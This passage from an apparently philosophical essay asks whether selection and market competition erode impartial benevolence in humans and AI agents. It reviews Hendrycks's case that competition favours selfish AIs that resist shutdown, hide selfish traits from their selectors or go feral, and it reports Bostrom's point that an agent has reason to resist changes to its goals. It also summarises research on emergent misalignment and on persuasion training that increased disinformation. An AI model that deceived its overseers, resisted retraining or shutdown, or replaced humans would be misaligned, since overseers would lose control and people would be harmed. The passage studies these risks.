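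A critic can avoid this tension by finding an evolutionary source for benevolence. Andes argues that the belief in impartial benevolence is open to debunking too, because it depends on an evolved concern about harm. If so, selection might preserve some of it, but its origin would be as suspect as that of egoism.

### Believing, being moved and acting

Three drivers on the winter road all believe that the stranger's good counts as much as their own. The first has no wish to stop and drives on. The second wants to stop but wants even more to get home, and also drives on. The third stops and loses twenty minutes. If the first two are otherwise alike, selection cannot favour one over the other, because they do the same thing. Beliefs and motives affect fitness only through what people do, including what they say and whom they choose as friends.

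As Davies summarises it, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument concerns a creature that is "fully motivated" by impartial benevolence and gives no extra weight to its own survival. Few people who accept this principle are like that. Even if judging an act right always brings a desire to do it, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer think, that desire may be weak, so people can see that the principle is true without acting on it.

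A belief in impartial benevolence survives more easily if it rarely changes what anyone does, because it then puts its holders at little disadvantage. Its survival therefore needs less explaining and is weaker evidence of where the belief came from. If people accept the principle but don't stop to help a stranger, their belief is also of little use to the stranger.

### How a costly disposition can persist

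Selection does not always remove a disposition that reduces fitness. The selection may be too weak, or the disposition may be linked to a useful trait. People may also accept the principle without acting on it much, or teaching and reflection may keep bringing it back.

For most of human history, selection could rarely act against impartial benevolence, because people in small groups seldom had the chance to make a large sacrifice for a stranger. Explicit versions of the principle are also fairly recent. Suppose that people have held it for 2,500 years, or 100 generations, that children inherit it from their parents, and that believers leave 1 per cent fewer descendants than others in each generation. The ratio of believers to non-believers would have fallen to about 37 per cent of its original value. If believers left 10 per cent fewer, the ratio would have fallen to about one 38,000th of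 that value. Weak selection could therefore explain why a mild form of the principle survived, but probably not why a form that regularly required large sacrifices did.

The economist Herbert Simon suggested that altruism persists because people who readily absorb what others teach them do better overall, even if some of what they absorb is costly. Gintis (2003) turned this idea into a mathematical model in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*. In the model, a gene enables people to internalise norms, meaning they come to value certain behaviour for its own sake. One norm, such as good hygiene, raises their fitness. Another, such as bravery, benefits the group but reduces the fitness of those who follow it by a fraction s.

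Children can learn both norms from their parents, and those who don't may learn them from other people. The strength of this wider teaching is γ. A population in which everyone follows both norms appears to be stable when s is less than γ. But people also notice who is doing well and copy them. If α is the strength of this tendency, the costly norm is stable only when

α < (γ − s) / (1 − γ)

For example, if γ is 0.30 and s is 0.05, α can be as high as about 0.36. If s rises to 0.25, α has to stay below about 0.07.

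Gintis expects this kind of copying to be fairly weak, because people take in many norms together and can seriously question only a few. He also argues that a mutation is unlikely to make people reject only the altruistic norms, because these have no clear common feature that a gene could respond to. If a gene did block one of them, others would take its place.

Gintis's model fits bravery or loyalty better than impartial benevolence. He simulated 256 groups with a norm that reduced fitness by between 1 and 10 per cent. The share of people following it rose from 10 per cent to over 85 per cent, but the norms that spread were those that benefited the groups that held them, whereas much of the benefit of impartial benevolence goes to outsiders. Gintis also observes that no society has lasted long with incentives based on contributing according to ability and taking according to need. He suggests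 that people gain too much by abandoning such a principle.

The package claim describes a similar link between a disadvantageous belief and a useful ability. But that link protects only people's ability to see that impartial benevolence is true, not their willingness to act on it.

A mother can accept that other children matter as much as her own and still spend nearly all her income on her own. She then gives up little by holding this belief, and she can pass it on to her children, students or readers. This probably describes many people who accept the principle of impartial benevolence, because following it strictly would change almost everything they do.

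People also keep learning the principle from others or working it out for themselves. Darwin thought that once a few people honoured and practised sympathy for all sentient beings, it would spread "through instruction and example to the young". *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) develops this idea, arguing that people tend to adopt norms that many others accept, and that contact with outsiders makes it easier to see things from their point of view and sympathise with them.

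The psychological tendencies behind this process probably helped our ancestors to cooperate, but they can also spread behaviour that lowers fitness. The article draws a parallel with the fall in birth rates in developed countries. People admire successful professionals and imitate them, including their choice to have few children, so lower fertility can spread even though those who adopt it leave fewer descendants.

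Some of the evidence comes from surveys. The sociologist Christian Welzel found that support for freedom of choice and equality of opportunity was greater in societies with more internet access. Internet access alone accounted for 67 per cent of the variation, but years of schooling alone accounted for 64 per cent and income per head for 57 per cent. These factors overlap so much that the figures cannot show that contact between people was the cause.

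*The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* also covers a weaker attitude than impartial benevolence. It counts people as benevolent if they give everyone's good some moral weight, even if they give their own families' good more. Teaching and contact may explain why this attitude is common. Impartial benevolence itself probably persists because some people in each generation reason their way to it and others learn it from them. The paper leaves open whether selection will eventually remove even the weaker attitude, since that depends on whether selection is stronger than teaching and contact.

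### A model with three types

A simple model shows how quickly a costly disposition can disappear, and why this depends on its rivals. Suppose that a population can contain three types:

| Type | Reasons well | Acts on impartial benevolence | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 1.15 |
| B | No | No | 1.00 |
| C | Yes | No | 1.20 |

Fitness here is the average number of copies each member leaves in a round. A round is a generation for people and might be a month for AI agents that companies replace often. In this example, reasoning adds 0.20 to fitness and benevolence subtracts 0.05. Both numbers are invented.

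If only A and B exist, A displaces B. The ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.15 each round, so A rises from 1 per cent of the population to 50 per cent in about 33 rounds, and to 99 per cent in another 33. A spreads despite its benevolence, because it reasons well and B does not, but an observer might wrongly conclude that selection favours benevolence.

Now suppose that B has gone, and that C makes up 1 per cent of the population and A the other 99 per cent. Each round multiplies the ratio of A to C by 1.15/1.20, or about 0.958. The ratio starts at 99, and the two types are equally common when it reaches 1. The number of rounds this takes, n, is given by

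99 × (1.15/1.20)ⁿ = 1

so n = ln 99 / ln(1.20/1.15), which is about 108. That is 2,700 years if a round is a 25-year generation, but only 9 years if it is a month. After another 108 rounds, A is down to 1 per cent.

Other assumptions give different times:

| Assumption | Rounds until A falls to 50% | At 25 years a round | At one month a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 108 | 2,700 years | 9 years |
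| Benevolence costs 0.10 | 53 | about 1,300 years | about 4 years |
| Benevolence costs 0.01 | 549 | about 13,700 years | about 46 years |
| C starts as one in a million | 325 | about 8,100 years | about 27 years |
| Everyone shares the benefits of A's help | about 128 | 3,200 years | about 11 years |

Making C much rarer at the start delays the result less than one might expect, because C's advantage compounds every round. How much an agent loses by being benevolent matters more.

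The last row drops the original model's unrealistic assumption that A's help benefits nobody in the population. It assumes instead that the help adds five times as much fitness as A loses by giving it, and that A and C benefit equally. A population of only A then has a fitness of 1.40, while one of only C has 1.20. C still takes over because it receives as much help as A and gives none, and everyone ends up worse off. The outcome could be different if benevolent agents mostly helped each other.

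Teaching can stop the decline. If 2 per cent of C become benevolent in each round, A settles at about 48 per cent of the population. If more than about 4.2 per cent do, C eventually disappears. These figures assume that nobody stops being benevolent. If some did, teachers would have to persuade more people.

The result also depends on whether C can arise at all. If the package claim is true, creatures whose reasoning led only to useful conclusions are unlikely to evolve, even if they would do better than we do. This is because, as Davies explains, evolution produces traits that work well enough, not necessarily the best ones. But C may instead fully understand the principle and not act on it.

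Many people are like this, reasoning well and putting their families first. The model shows which way selection pushes when good reasoners differ in how benevolently they act. It does not describe human history, since probably no human population has ever been close to 99 per cent strictly benevolent. Whether developers can build an AI system of type C is a separate question about how such systems learn.

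### What survival or loss would show about truth

If C replaced A, this would not refute impartial benevolence. If all astronomers stayed childless and taught nobody, knowledge of the planets' orbits would die out, but the planets would move as before. As Kahane stresses, explaining how a moral belief arose cannot show that it is false, and the same is true of explaining why it disappeared.

The loss would, however, make agreement a poor guide. De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to the independent agreement of careful thinkers. If selection removed the people who acted on the principle, and the belief disappeared with them, the remaining thinkers might all reject it. Their agreement would be weak evidence against the principle, because those who would have disagreed would be gone.

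If the principle survived instead, it would matter why. Suppose that customers prefer traders who treat everyone fairly, so these traders prosper and others imitate them. They may sincerely believe that everyone's good counts equally, but this belief would have brought them just as much business if it had been false, and that success could explain why it spread. The belief would then be open to the debunking argument that impartial benevolence was supposed to escape. The principle might also have become narrower in practice, since a trader who is fair to every customer may still drive past a stranger who needs help on an empty road.

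De Lazari-Radek and Singer couldn't easily defend impartial benevolence by comparing useful moral beliefs to useful arithmetic, as Crisp does, because their case against egoism depends on rejecting that comparison.

The success that a principle brings does not always explain why people accept it, though. If a choir admits only people who can read music, all its singers will be able to read music, but each of them can do so because she learned, not because she passed the audition. Similarly, if each fair trader arrived at impartial benevolence by his own reasoning, the traders' success would explain why there are so many of them, but not why any particular one believes the principle. His reasoning could still justify his belief if such reasoning leads to moral truth.

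It would be different if he had adopted the belief from a successful parent or employer without thinking about it. Success would then be part of why he holds it. An AI agent would be in much the same position if its developers had copied its values from an earlier model because customers liked them. Its endorsement of impartial benevolence would be evidence of what customers like, but not of what is true in ethics.

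## Whether competition selects AI agents as nature selects organisms

Developers copy some AI agents more often than others, and customers influence which ones. Over time this could change which values are common among AI agents, much as natural selection changes a species. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, and none of them mentions genes or living things:

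- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Inheritance: later individuals resemble the earlier ones they come from.
- Differential success: some variants leave more copies than others.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI agents will meet all three. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He expects many different AIs rather than a single dominant one, partly because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. The conditions can apply at several levels:

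| What varies | How later versions resemble earlier ones | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Model lines, such as GPT or Claude | Developers reuse designs, data and training methods | More people use the line |
| Fine-tuned versions of one model | Developers train new versions from existing ones | Firms keep the version and build on it |
| Agent configurations (a model's instructions, tools and memory) | Users copy and edit configurations that work | More users adopt the configuration |
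| Firms that deploy agents | Firms keep their own practices and imitate rivals | The firm grows |

Success at one level of competition can lead to failure at another. An agent that talks customers out of refunds may spread within a firm because it saves money. If customers then leave, the firm shrinks and runs fewer agents of every kind.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how the average level of any trait changes. Let z be how much of the trait an individual has and w the number of copies it leaves, with a bar for an average:

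Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

The covariance measures selection. It is negative when individuals with more of the trait leave fewer copies. The rest of the equation measures how much copies differ from their originals, for instance because a developer has retrained them.

Suppose a firm runs 100 copies each of two customer-service agents. One tells customers when the firm has overcharged them (z = 1) and the other keeps quiet (z = 0). The quiet agent makes more money, so the next quarter the firm runs 80 copies of the honest agent and 120 of the quiet one. Selection has lowered the honest share by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4. If the developer also retrains 12 of the quiet copies to speak up, the honest share rises by 0.06, to 0.46. Whether AI agents that meet Lewontin's conditions become less honest or less benevolent therefore depends on which traits people reward and how much developers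 correct the agents.

### Hendrycks's argument that competition favours selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If it does, he concludes, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

He expects competition between firms and between countries to weaken human control. A company might check its agent's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake because checking is expensive. Companies that refused to hand over decisions to AI agents would lose to companies that handed them over. AI generations could also be short, so selection could change AIs far faster than it changes animals.

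Moral constraints may be a disadvantage in this competition. An agent that never breaks the law has fewer options than one whose only rule is not to get caught, since the second can also break the law when it can profit undetected. *AI and Evolution*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a similar argument that AIs which use all their resources to copy themselves will outcompete AIs which use some for human welfare. It also suggests that this kind of reasoning may underrate selection between groups. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, add that a constraint can change how others respond to the agent.

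Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The agent needn't intend this or care about itself. He often counts AIs as selfish if they are altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans, because helping similar agents spreads similar information. He also counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs. This definition is much broader than rational egoism, so his conclusion doesn't imply that competition will produce egoists.

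Writers on AI risk often appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as money and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Hendrycks replaces this with "fitness convergence". Different branches of life evolved eyes, teeth and camouflage independently, and he thinks different lines of AI could likewise come to share traits that get them copied. He suggests they could come to be useful, appear useful, preserve themselves and seek power. An agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither is trying to survive.

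Fitness convergence need not lead to extremes. Hendrycks thinks that an AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession, and that an agent may leave more copies of itself by giving up some of its power to its offspring. Impartially benevolent agents could share most of the traits he lists, since they can do more good if they stay in operation and have resources. But selection would act against them when they spent those resources on strangers.

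Hendrycks considers whether AIs would evolve to cooperate with humans anyway. Cooperation can evolve through reciprocity, as when vampire bats share blood with members of their group that have failed to feed. But reciprocity requires both sides to have something to offer, and he thinks humans would have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection and group selection would lead AIs to favour each other. He therefore expects AIs to cooperate among themselves and leave humans out, which would be a form of partiality.

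### Whether smarter AIs would be safe because they were moral

Hendrycks also discusses the hope that AIs will become more moral as they become more intelligent. He cites Singer's *The Expanding Circle*, since if better reasoning widened people's concern for others, it might do the same for AIs. Hendrycks argues that this would guarantee human safety only if three premises were all true:

1. Moral claims are true or false, and reasoning can show which.
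2. The true ones are good for humans when AIs act on them.
3. AIs that know what is right will act on it.

He thinks that any of these could be true, but that it would be foolish to stake humanity's future on all of them being true. Someone who was 80 per cent confident in each premise, given the ones before it, would be only about 51 per cent confident in all three.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that reasoning can reveal moral truths and that moral judgements motivate people. But Hendrycks points out that selfish motives often outweigh moral ones in people, and that the same might be true of AIs.

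Impartial benevolence is a problem mainly for the premise that true moral claims are good for humans. Hendrycks imagines an AI that believes utilitarianism is correct and controls some of the United States military's weapons. It would want people to be happy, but if it decided that humans use too much space and energy, it might conclude that replacing them with AIs is the most efficient way to increase pleasure in the world.

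That conclusion requires more than impartial benevolence. The AI must also believe that pleasure is good, that AIs can feel it, and that they would get more of it than humans from the same resources. Suppose the energy needed to keep one person alive at a well-being of 1 could run ten digital minds, each with a well-being of 1. An AI that wanted the largest possible total would prefer the ten minds. Another impartially benevolent AI might think that nobody loses anything by never existing, so creating the ten minds would not make up for killing the person. Impartial benevolence doesn't settle whether the well-being that someone would have is a reason to create them.

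The conclusion is harder to avoid if the ten minds already exist and will shut down without the energy. Their good then outweighs the person's, just as the good of a stranded family of four can outweigh the driver's.

The AI would also have to consider whether digital minds feel anything. If they don't, replacing people with them would destroy human happiness without creating any new happiness. But with ten digital minds for each person, an AI that maximised expected well-being would prefer replacement if it was more than 10 per cent confident that the minds were conscious.

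Other moral theories wouldn't guarantee human safety either. Hendrycks thinks an AI with a Kantian morality would refuse to lie to people or kill them, but need not care whether they flourished. An AI might instead follow John Rawls and ask what society it would choose if it did not know its place in it. It could still leave humans out, just as people who try this thought experiment rarely consider that they might turn out to be another animal, such as a cow.

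Whether AI agents keep impartial benevolence is therefore a separate question from whether humans are safe. An AI that replaced humanity to increase total well-being might be following the principle exactly and still be selfish by Hendrycks's definition, since it would fill the world with agents like itself.

Competition would remain a problem even if all three premises were true. Hendrycks argues that if some developers built altruistic AIs, others would build less altruistic ones that outcompeted them. The less altruistic AIs would resemble the agents in the three-type model that reason well but do not act on impartial benevolence.

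### Breeders and blind selection

Dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. They vary, they inherit traits from their parents, and some leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders selected for those traits. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development has so far been more like dog breeding than like evolution in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to argue that AIs will evolve, but he predicts selfishness from what happens when selection is blind, meaning that no one guides it toward a goal. Selection in the wild is blind in this sense, but dog breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they can kill any dog that attacks people or stop it from having puppies.

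The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. The evolution of AI is less Darwinian than that of animals because engineers can foresee some of the effects of a change, redesign large parts of a system at once, and borrow ideas from rival systems.

Boudry and Friederich observed that people decided which AI systems to develop and release, and that GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a future in which AIs increasingly produce their own successors, so the traits of later AIs depend on how well earlier ones designed and propagated their descendants. Boudry and Friederich think that such AIs would plan their successors too, and see no reason why selection would then be any blinder than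 it is under human breeders.

They agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral" by copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. If this went on for many generations, they would expect the AIs to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026).

Hendrycks anticipated the comparison with breeding and replied that people choose AIs under competitive pressure, so they often select what keeps them in business rather than what they would ideally want. An AI that understood the selection criteria could also hide its selfish traits, and people may find it hard to remove an agent once they depend on it.

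Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be somewhat selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. Deception could still explain why the selfishness persisted, if the selfishness arose by accident or during training.

Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition always makes technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures, Pan Am lost passengers' trust and faced costly legal settlements, which contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer too. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has a wider range of uses and that its workings are harder to understand, but point out that early farmers bred crops without knowing any genetics. Those crops sometimes turned out to be poisonous. A plane crash or a poisonous potato is easier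 to recognise than an agent that hides its faults.

Neither side gives much reason to expect impartial benevolence. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since an army might select the most lethal one. Even gentle AIs could be partial. Suppose a tenant uses an agent to negotiate her rent with an elderly landlord who needs the money more than she does. An impartially benevolent agent might agree to pay more. The tenant would probably prefer one that bargained honestly but took her side. If most customers choose this way, the agents that spread will be honest, helpful and loyal to their users.

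### A model of machines that copy themselves

In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such extreme conclusions without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model to assume that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend AIs that please them, and that people can use principal–agent contracts, which reward an agent for serving its employer's interests. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, and thought it important to ask how much ruthlessness they would choose.

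*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) provides one such model. Firms use machines and electricity to make consumer goods and more machines. Each machine runs software that sets a number h. If the machine has enough electricity, it makes h copies of itself, then uses any remaining capacity to make consumer goods. People decide how much electricity each machine gets. The efficient arrangement is h = 1, where a machine replaces itself and then makes only consumer goods.

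Suppose each machine receives enough electricity to produce 3 units each round. An efficient machine makes 1 copy of itself and 2 units of consumer goods. A software error then produces 100 machines with h = 1.1, which make on average 1.1 copies of themselves and 1.9 units of consumer goods. If firms can't tell the machines apart, there will be about 259 faulty machines after ten rounds, while the number of efficient machines stays the same.

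As the machines multiply, they share a fixed supply of electricity, so each produces less. Machines with a still higher h can spread in the same way. The economy ends up with machines that produce only enough to replace themselves, and people have nothing to consume.

Whether this happens depends on what buyers can observe:

| What buyers know about a machine | Result |
|---|---|
| Its exact software | The efficient economy can be stable, because machines that copy themselves too much fetch low prices and firms give them less electricity |
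| Nothing | The only stable outcome leaves people with nothing to consume |
| An imperfect signal of how many machines it makes | The same, however accurate the signal is |

Better monitoring doesn't prevent the collapse because software errors can be very small. Suppose that an error of size ε gives a machine a reproductive advantage of ε, and that the market imposes a penalty of 5ε². An error of 0.5 brings an advantage of 0.5 and a penalty of 1.25, so it dies out. An error of 0.1 brings an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, so it spreads. If better monitoring made the penalty ten times larger, errors smaller than 0.02 would still spread. These figures are invented, but Ely and Szentes prove that for small enough errors the penalty shrinks faster than the advantage.

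The model meets Cowen's request only in part. Firms choose how to use machines and prices depend on performance, but people neither choose AIs that please them nor offer AIs contracts. Nobody repairs the software either, and if firms restored the original code in every new machine, small errors could not build up. The model therefore shows that market prices may fail to control machines that copy themselves too much, but it doesn't show that careful breeders would fail.

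It also has no moral agents, since h measures only how much a machine copies itself. But impartially benevolent agents could face the same problem. If an agent spent some of its resources on strangers, a version that spent slightly less could make slightly more copies, and buyers might not notice the difference.

### Training language models to win

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how competition for an audience changes language models. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for political candidates and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news article, they had the model write two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between the messages, and El and Zou trained the model on the one the majority preferred. In a version called text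 feedback, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

Training usually made the models more persuasive. After text feedback, Llama beat its original version in about 56 per cent of sales contests, and Qwen did so in about 57.5 per cent of social media contests. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. These are the percentages of messages that it flagged before training and after text feedback:

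| Content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

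Across both training methods, GPT-4o flagged more messages from the trained models than from the original models in 18 of 20 comparisons. In the other two, both for Llama's disinformation on social media, it flagged fewer. The increases occurred even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. One message described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, although the news article gave it as at least 78.

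Some of the figures in the abstract make the trade-off look neater than it was. The reported 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media was from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of Qwen's messages. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from versions of Llama that El and Zou trained in different ways. The election figures combine results from Llama and Qwen. Text feedback increased Qwen's misrepresentation in sales by about 40 per cent but barely improved its sales, so the false claims were not always what persuaded people.

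El and Zou tested one result on real people. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, participants preferred those from the trained version of Llama 520 times (56.2 per cent). A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.00016). The result suggests that training on simulated customers can also make a model more persuasive to real ones, but it does not suggest that people prefer false descriptions.

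The experiment resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild, because an audience chose every winning message. The audience didn't ask for falsehoods but still got more of them, which supports Hendrycks's view that appearing useful can be enough to succeed. A developer who also rejected false messages might have got better results, as Boudry and Friederich would expect. Researchers could train models on randomly chosen messages to measure how much of the change came from competition rather than additional training.

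El and Zou measured honesty and harmful content, which are different from impartial concern. A seller can be honest purely out of self-interest. El and Zou also cite studies in which repeated interactions between language models led to cooperation and social norms. Cooperation is closer to impartial benevolence, but an agent may cooperate only with partners who are likely to cooperate in return.

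A direct test could imitate the winter road example. Agents would compete to make money for their users, and would sometimes have a chance to help a stranger at a small cost when they had reason to think nobody would find out. Researchers would copy the most profitable agents after each round and measure whether later generations helped less. They would also have to vary the cost to the user and the benefit to the stranger, because an agent that helped only when the cost was trivial would be kind but would not be giving the stranger's good the same weight as its user's.

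## Whether AI agents can keep their reasoning and lose benevolence

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's package claim, that useful reasoning and moral insight had to evolve together, is only about evolution. AI companies usually train a language model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it much of its knowledge and skill, and then train it further to shape how it behaves. They can change the later training without changing the earlier training. So even if the package claim is true of people, companies might be able to build agents like type C in the three-type model, which reason well but don't act on impartial benevolence. Such agents might or might not still judge that everyone's good counts equally.

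### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a highly intelligent AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

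Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mean more by "reason". They think Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, whereas Bostrom takes no stand on that and says only that the man could still be very intelligent. All three could be right, because an AI might plan very well but lack whatever people use to grasp moral truths.

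David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI could know every moral truth and have no desire to act on it. Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, though. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

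The opposing view is that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth is moved to act on it. The forum post *the domain of orthogonality* uses this view to argue that the orthogonality thesis applies less widely than Bostrom suggests. An AI that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would have to predict how people would try to stop it, so it would have to understand the morals that guide them. If those morals include objective truths that motivate whoever understands them, the AI would come to care about these truths and change its plans. The post admits that this might not work if the AI were so powerful that people's reactions made no difference.

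An AI can predict what people will do by knowing what they believe is right, without knowing whether those beliefs are true. An atheist historian can predict where medieval pilgrims went without wanting to join them. Most people also put their families first, so an AI that absorbed the morals behind human behaviour would probably learn partiality.

Bostrom gives some reason to think a benevolent AI would try to stay benevolent. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to them. He mentions exceptions, such as when storing or processing part of a goal takes more resources than that part is likely to be worth. An agent that handled invoices all day and almost never met a stranger in need might drop its concern for strangers for that reason. An agent's wish to keep its goals also does little to stop a developer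 from retraining it.

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he says it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a particular goal would be easy. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can in practice remove an agent's benevolence and leave its reasoning intact.

### Judging an act right without doing it

De Lazari-Radek and Singer's impartial rationalism is a claim about normative reasons, so it doesn't guarantee that an agent who accepts it will act on it. According to Schultz, they hold that such reasons can motivate "to some degree".

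Singer himself accepts impartial benevolence and gives a good deal of money away, but the principle doesn't fully control what he does. In *Twenty Questions*, an interview for the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, the editors asked why he had not given a kidney to someone who needed one. Singer agrees that donating would harm him much less than it would benefit a person on dialysis. He cites an estimate that the risk of serious complications is 1 in 4,000, and says that his failure to donate is "not ethically defensible". He explains that he gives more weight to his own interests, and to those of people close to him, than he should.

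Language models can show a similar gap. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what models judge to be right with what they choose when a scenario pressures them to do otherwise, and concludes that post-training, the training that follows text prediction, determines whether they act on their own judgement. Two models with such a gap chose more in line with their judgement when they first thought about what was at stake. In one of them, OLMo-3-Instruct, this lowered the probability of the wrong choice by about 8 percentage points more than an unrelated thinking task of the same length. Only 8 per cent of its attempts at careful reasoning finished within the 512-token limit (tokens are words or parts of words), so most of its choices followed reasoning that had been cut short. Naming the relevant norm, without any reasoning, produced about a third of the effect.

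This suggests that an agent that still accepts impartial benevolence might act on it more often if it thought first. The finding gives no reason to expect the same of an agent whose judgement has become partial, because thinking brought the models closer to judgements they already had.

### What narrow training does to a model's values

Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that it may be difficult for developers to change one value at a time, and so to remove an agent's concern for strangers while keeping everything else. In these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small set of examples that are bad in one narrow way, such as code with security holes. The model then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions too.

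*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, one fine-tuned on medicine, one on finance and one on sports. Each answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, and 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also found that misaligned fine-tuning had broad effects in every model and subject it covered, while fine-tuning on good examples rarely did. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened patterns of activity inside the models connected with manipulation and mockery, and weakened those connected with refusal and empathetic language. A model's values may therefore form a group of their own, so that harmful training on one affects the rest.

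Other studies found weaker or less regular effects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67). The models learned their training task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90 per cent of their performance on the task. But in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found none that taught it equally well and clearly did more to preserve the model's broader values.

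Researchers can also target a model's internal activity. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed one pattern of this activity, a "persona direction", throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, and the model kept the coding skill it learned from fine-tuning. Suppressing a random pattern instead left misalignment at 4.4 per cent. But the method is unreliable. When researchers steered a model away from the persona direction during a fuller kind of fine-tuning, misalignment rose from about 24 to about 51 per cent.

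Misalignment is also often reversible. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on correct examples weakened the internal features most responsible for it. But when the researchers tried to use health examples to repair a model trained on insecure code, a feature they call the "toxic persona" weakened without returning to its original level. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a second round of fine-tuning on good examples usually made misalignment rare, even when those examples were largely unrelated to the original bad ones.

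Some of these results may reflect how researchers measured them. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that a damaged model can look like a malicious one, because a single misalignment score may also pick up a loss of ability. Their benchmark therefore tracks ability separately. Using it on 8 models and 13 sets of training examples, they found that models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways.

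Together, the experiments suggest that a model's values depend more on each other than on its skills. This counts against the package claim for AI, since a model can keep at least the skill it has just learned while its values get better or worse. But the dependence among values also makes type C harder to build than the three-type model assumes. A company that carelessly trained an agent to ignore strangers might get one that also deceived its customers, who might then stop using it.

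None of these studies measured impartial benevolence. An agent that was honest, polite and entirely on its user's side could pass most tests for misalignment. A more direct experiment would be to fine-tune a model on thousands of tasks in which an agent, without lying or breaking any rules, takes its user's side against a stranger who needs the money more. Researchers would check whether the model still reasoned as well, still said that everyone's good counts equally, and was still as willing to help strangers in unrelated tasks. If only its willingness to help strangers had fallen, the model would be a clear case of type C.

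### Whether more reasoning brings more impartiality

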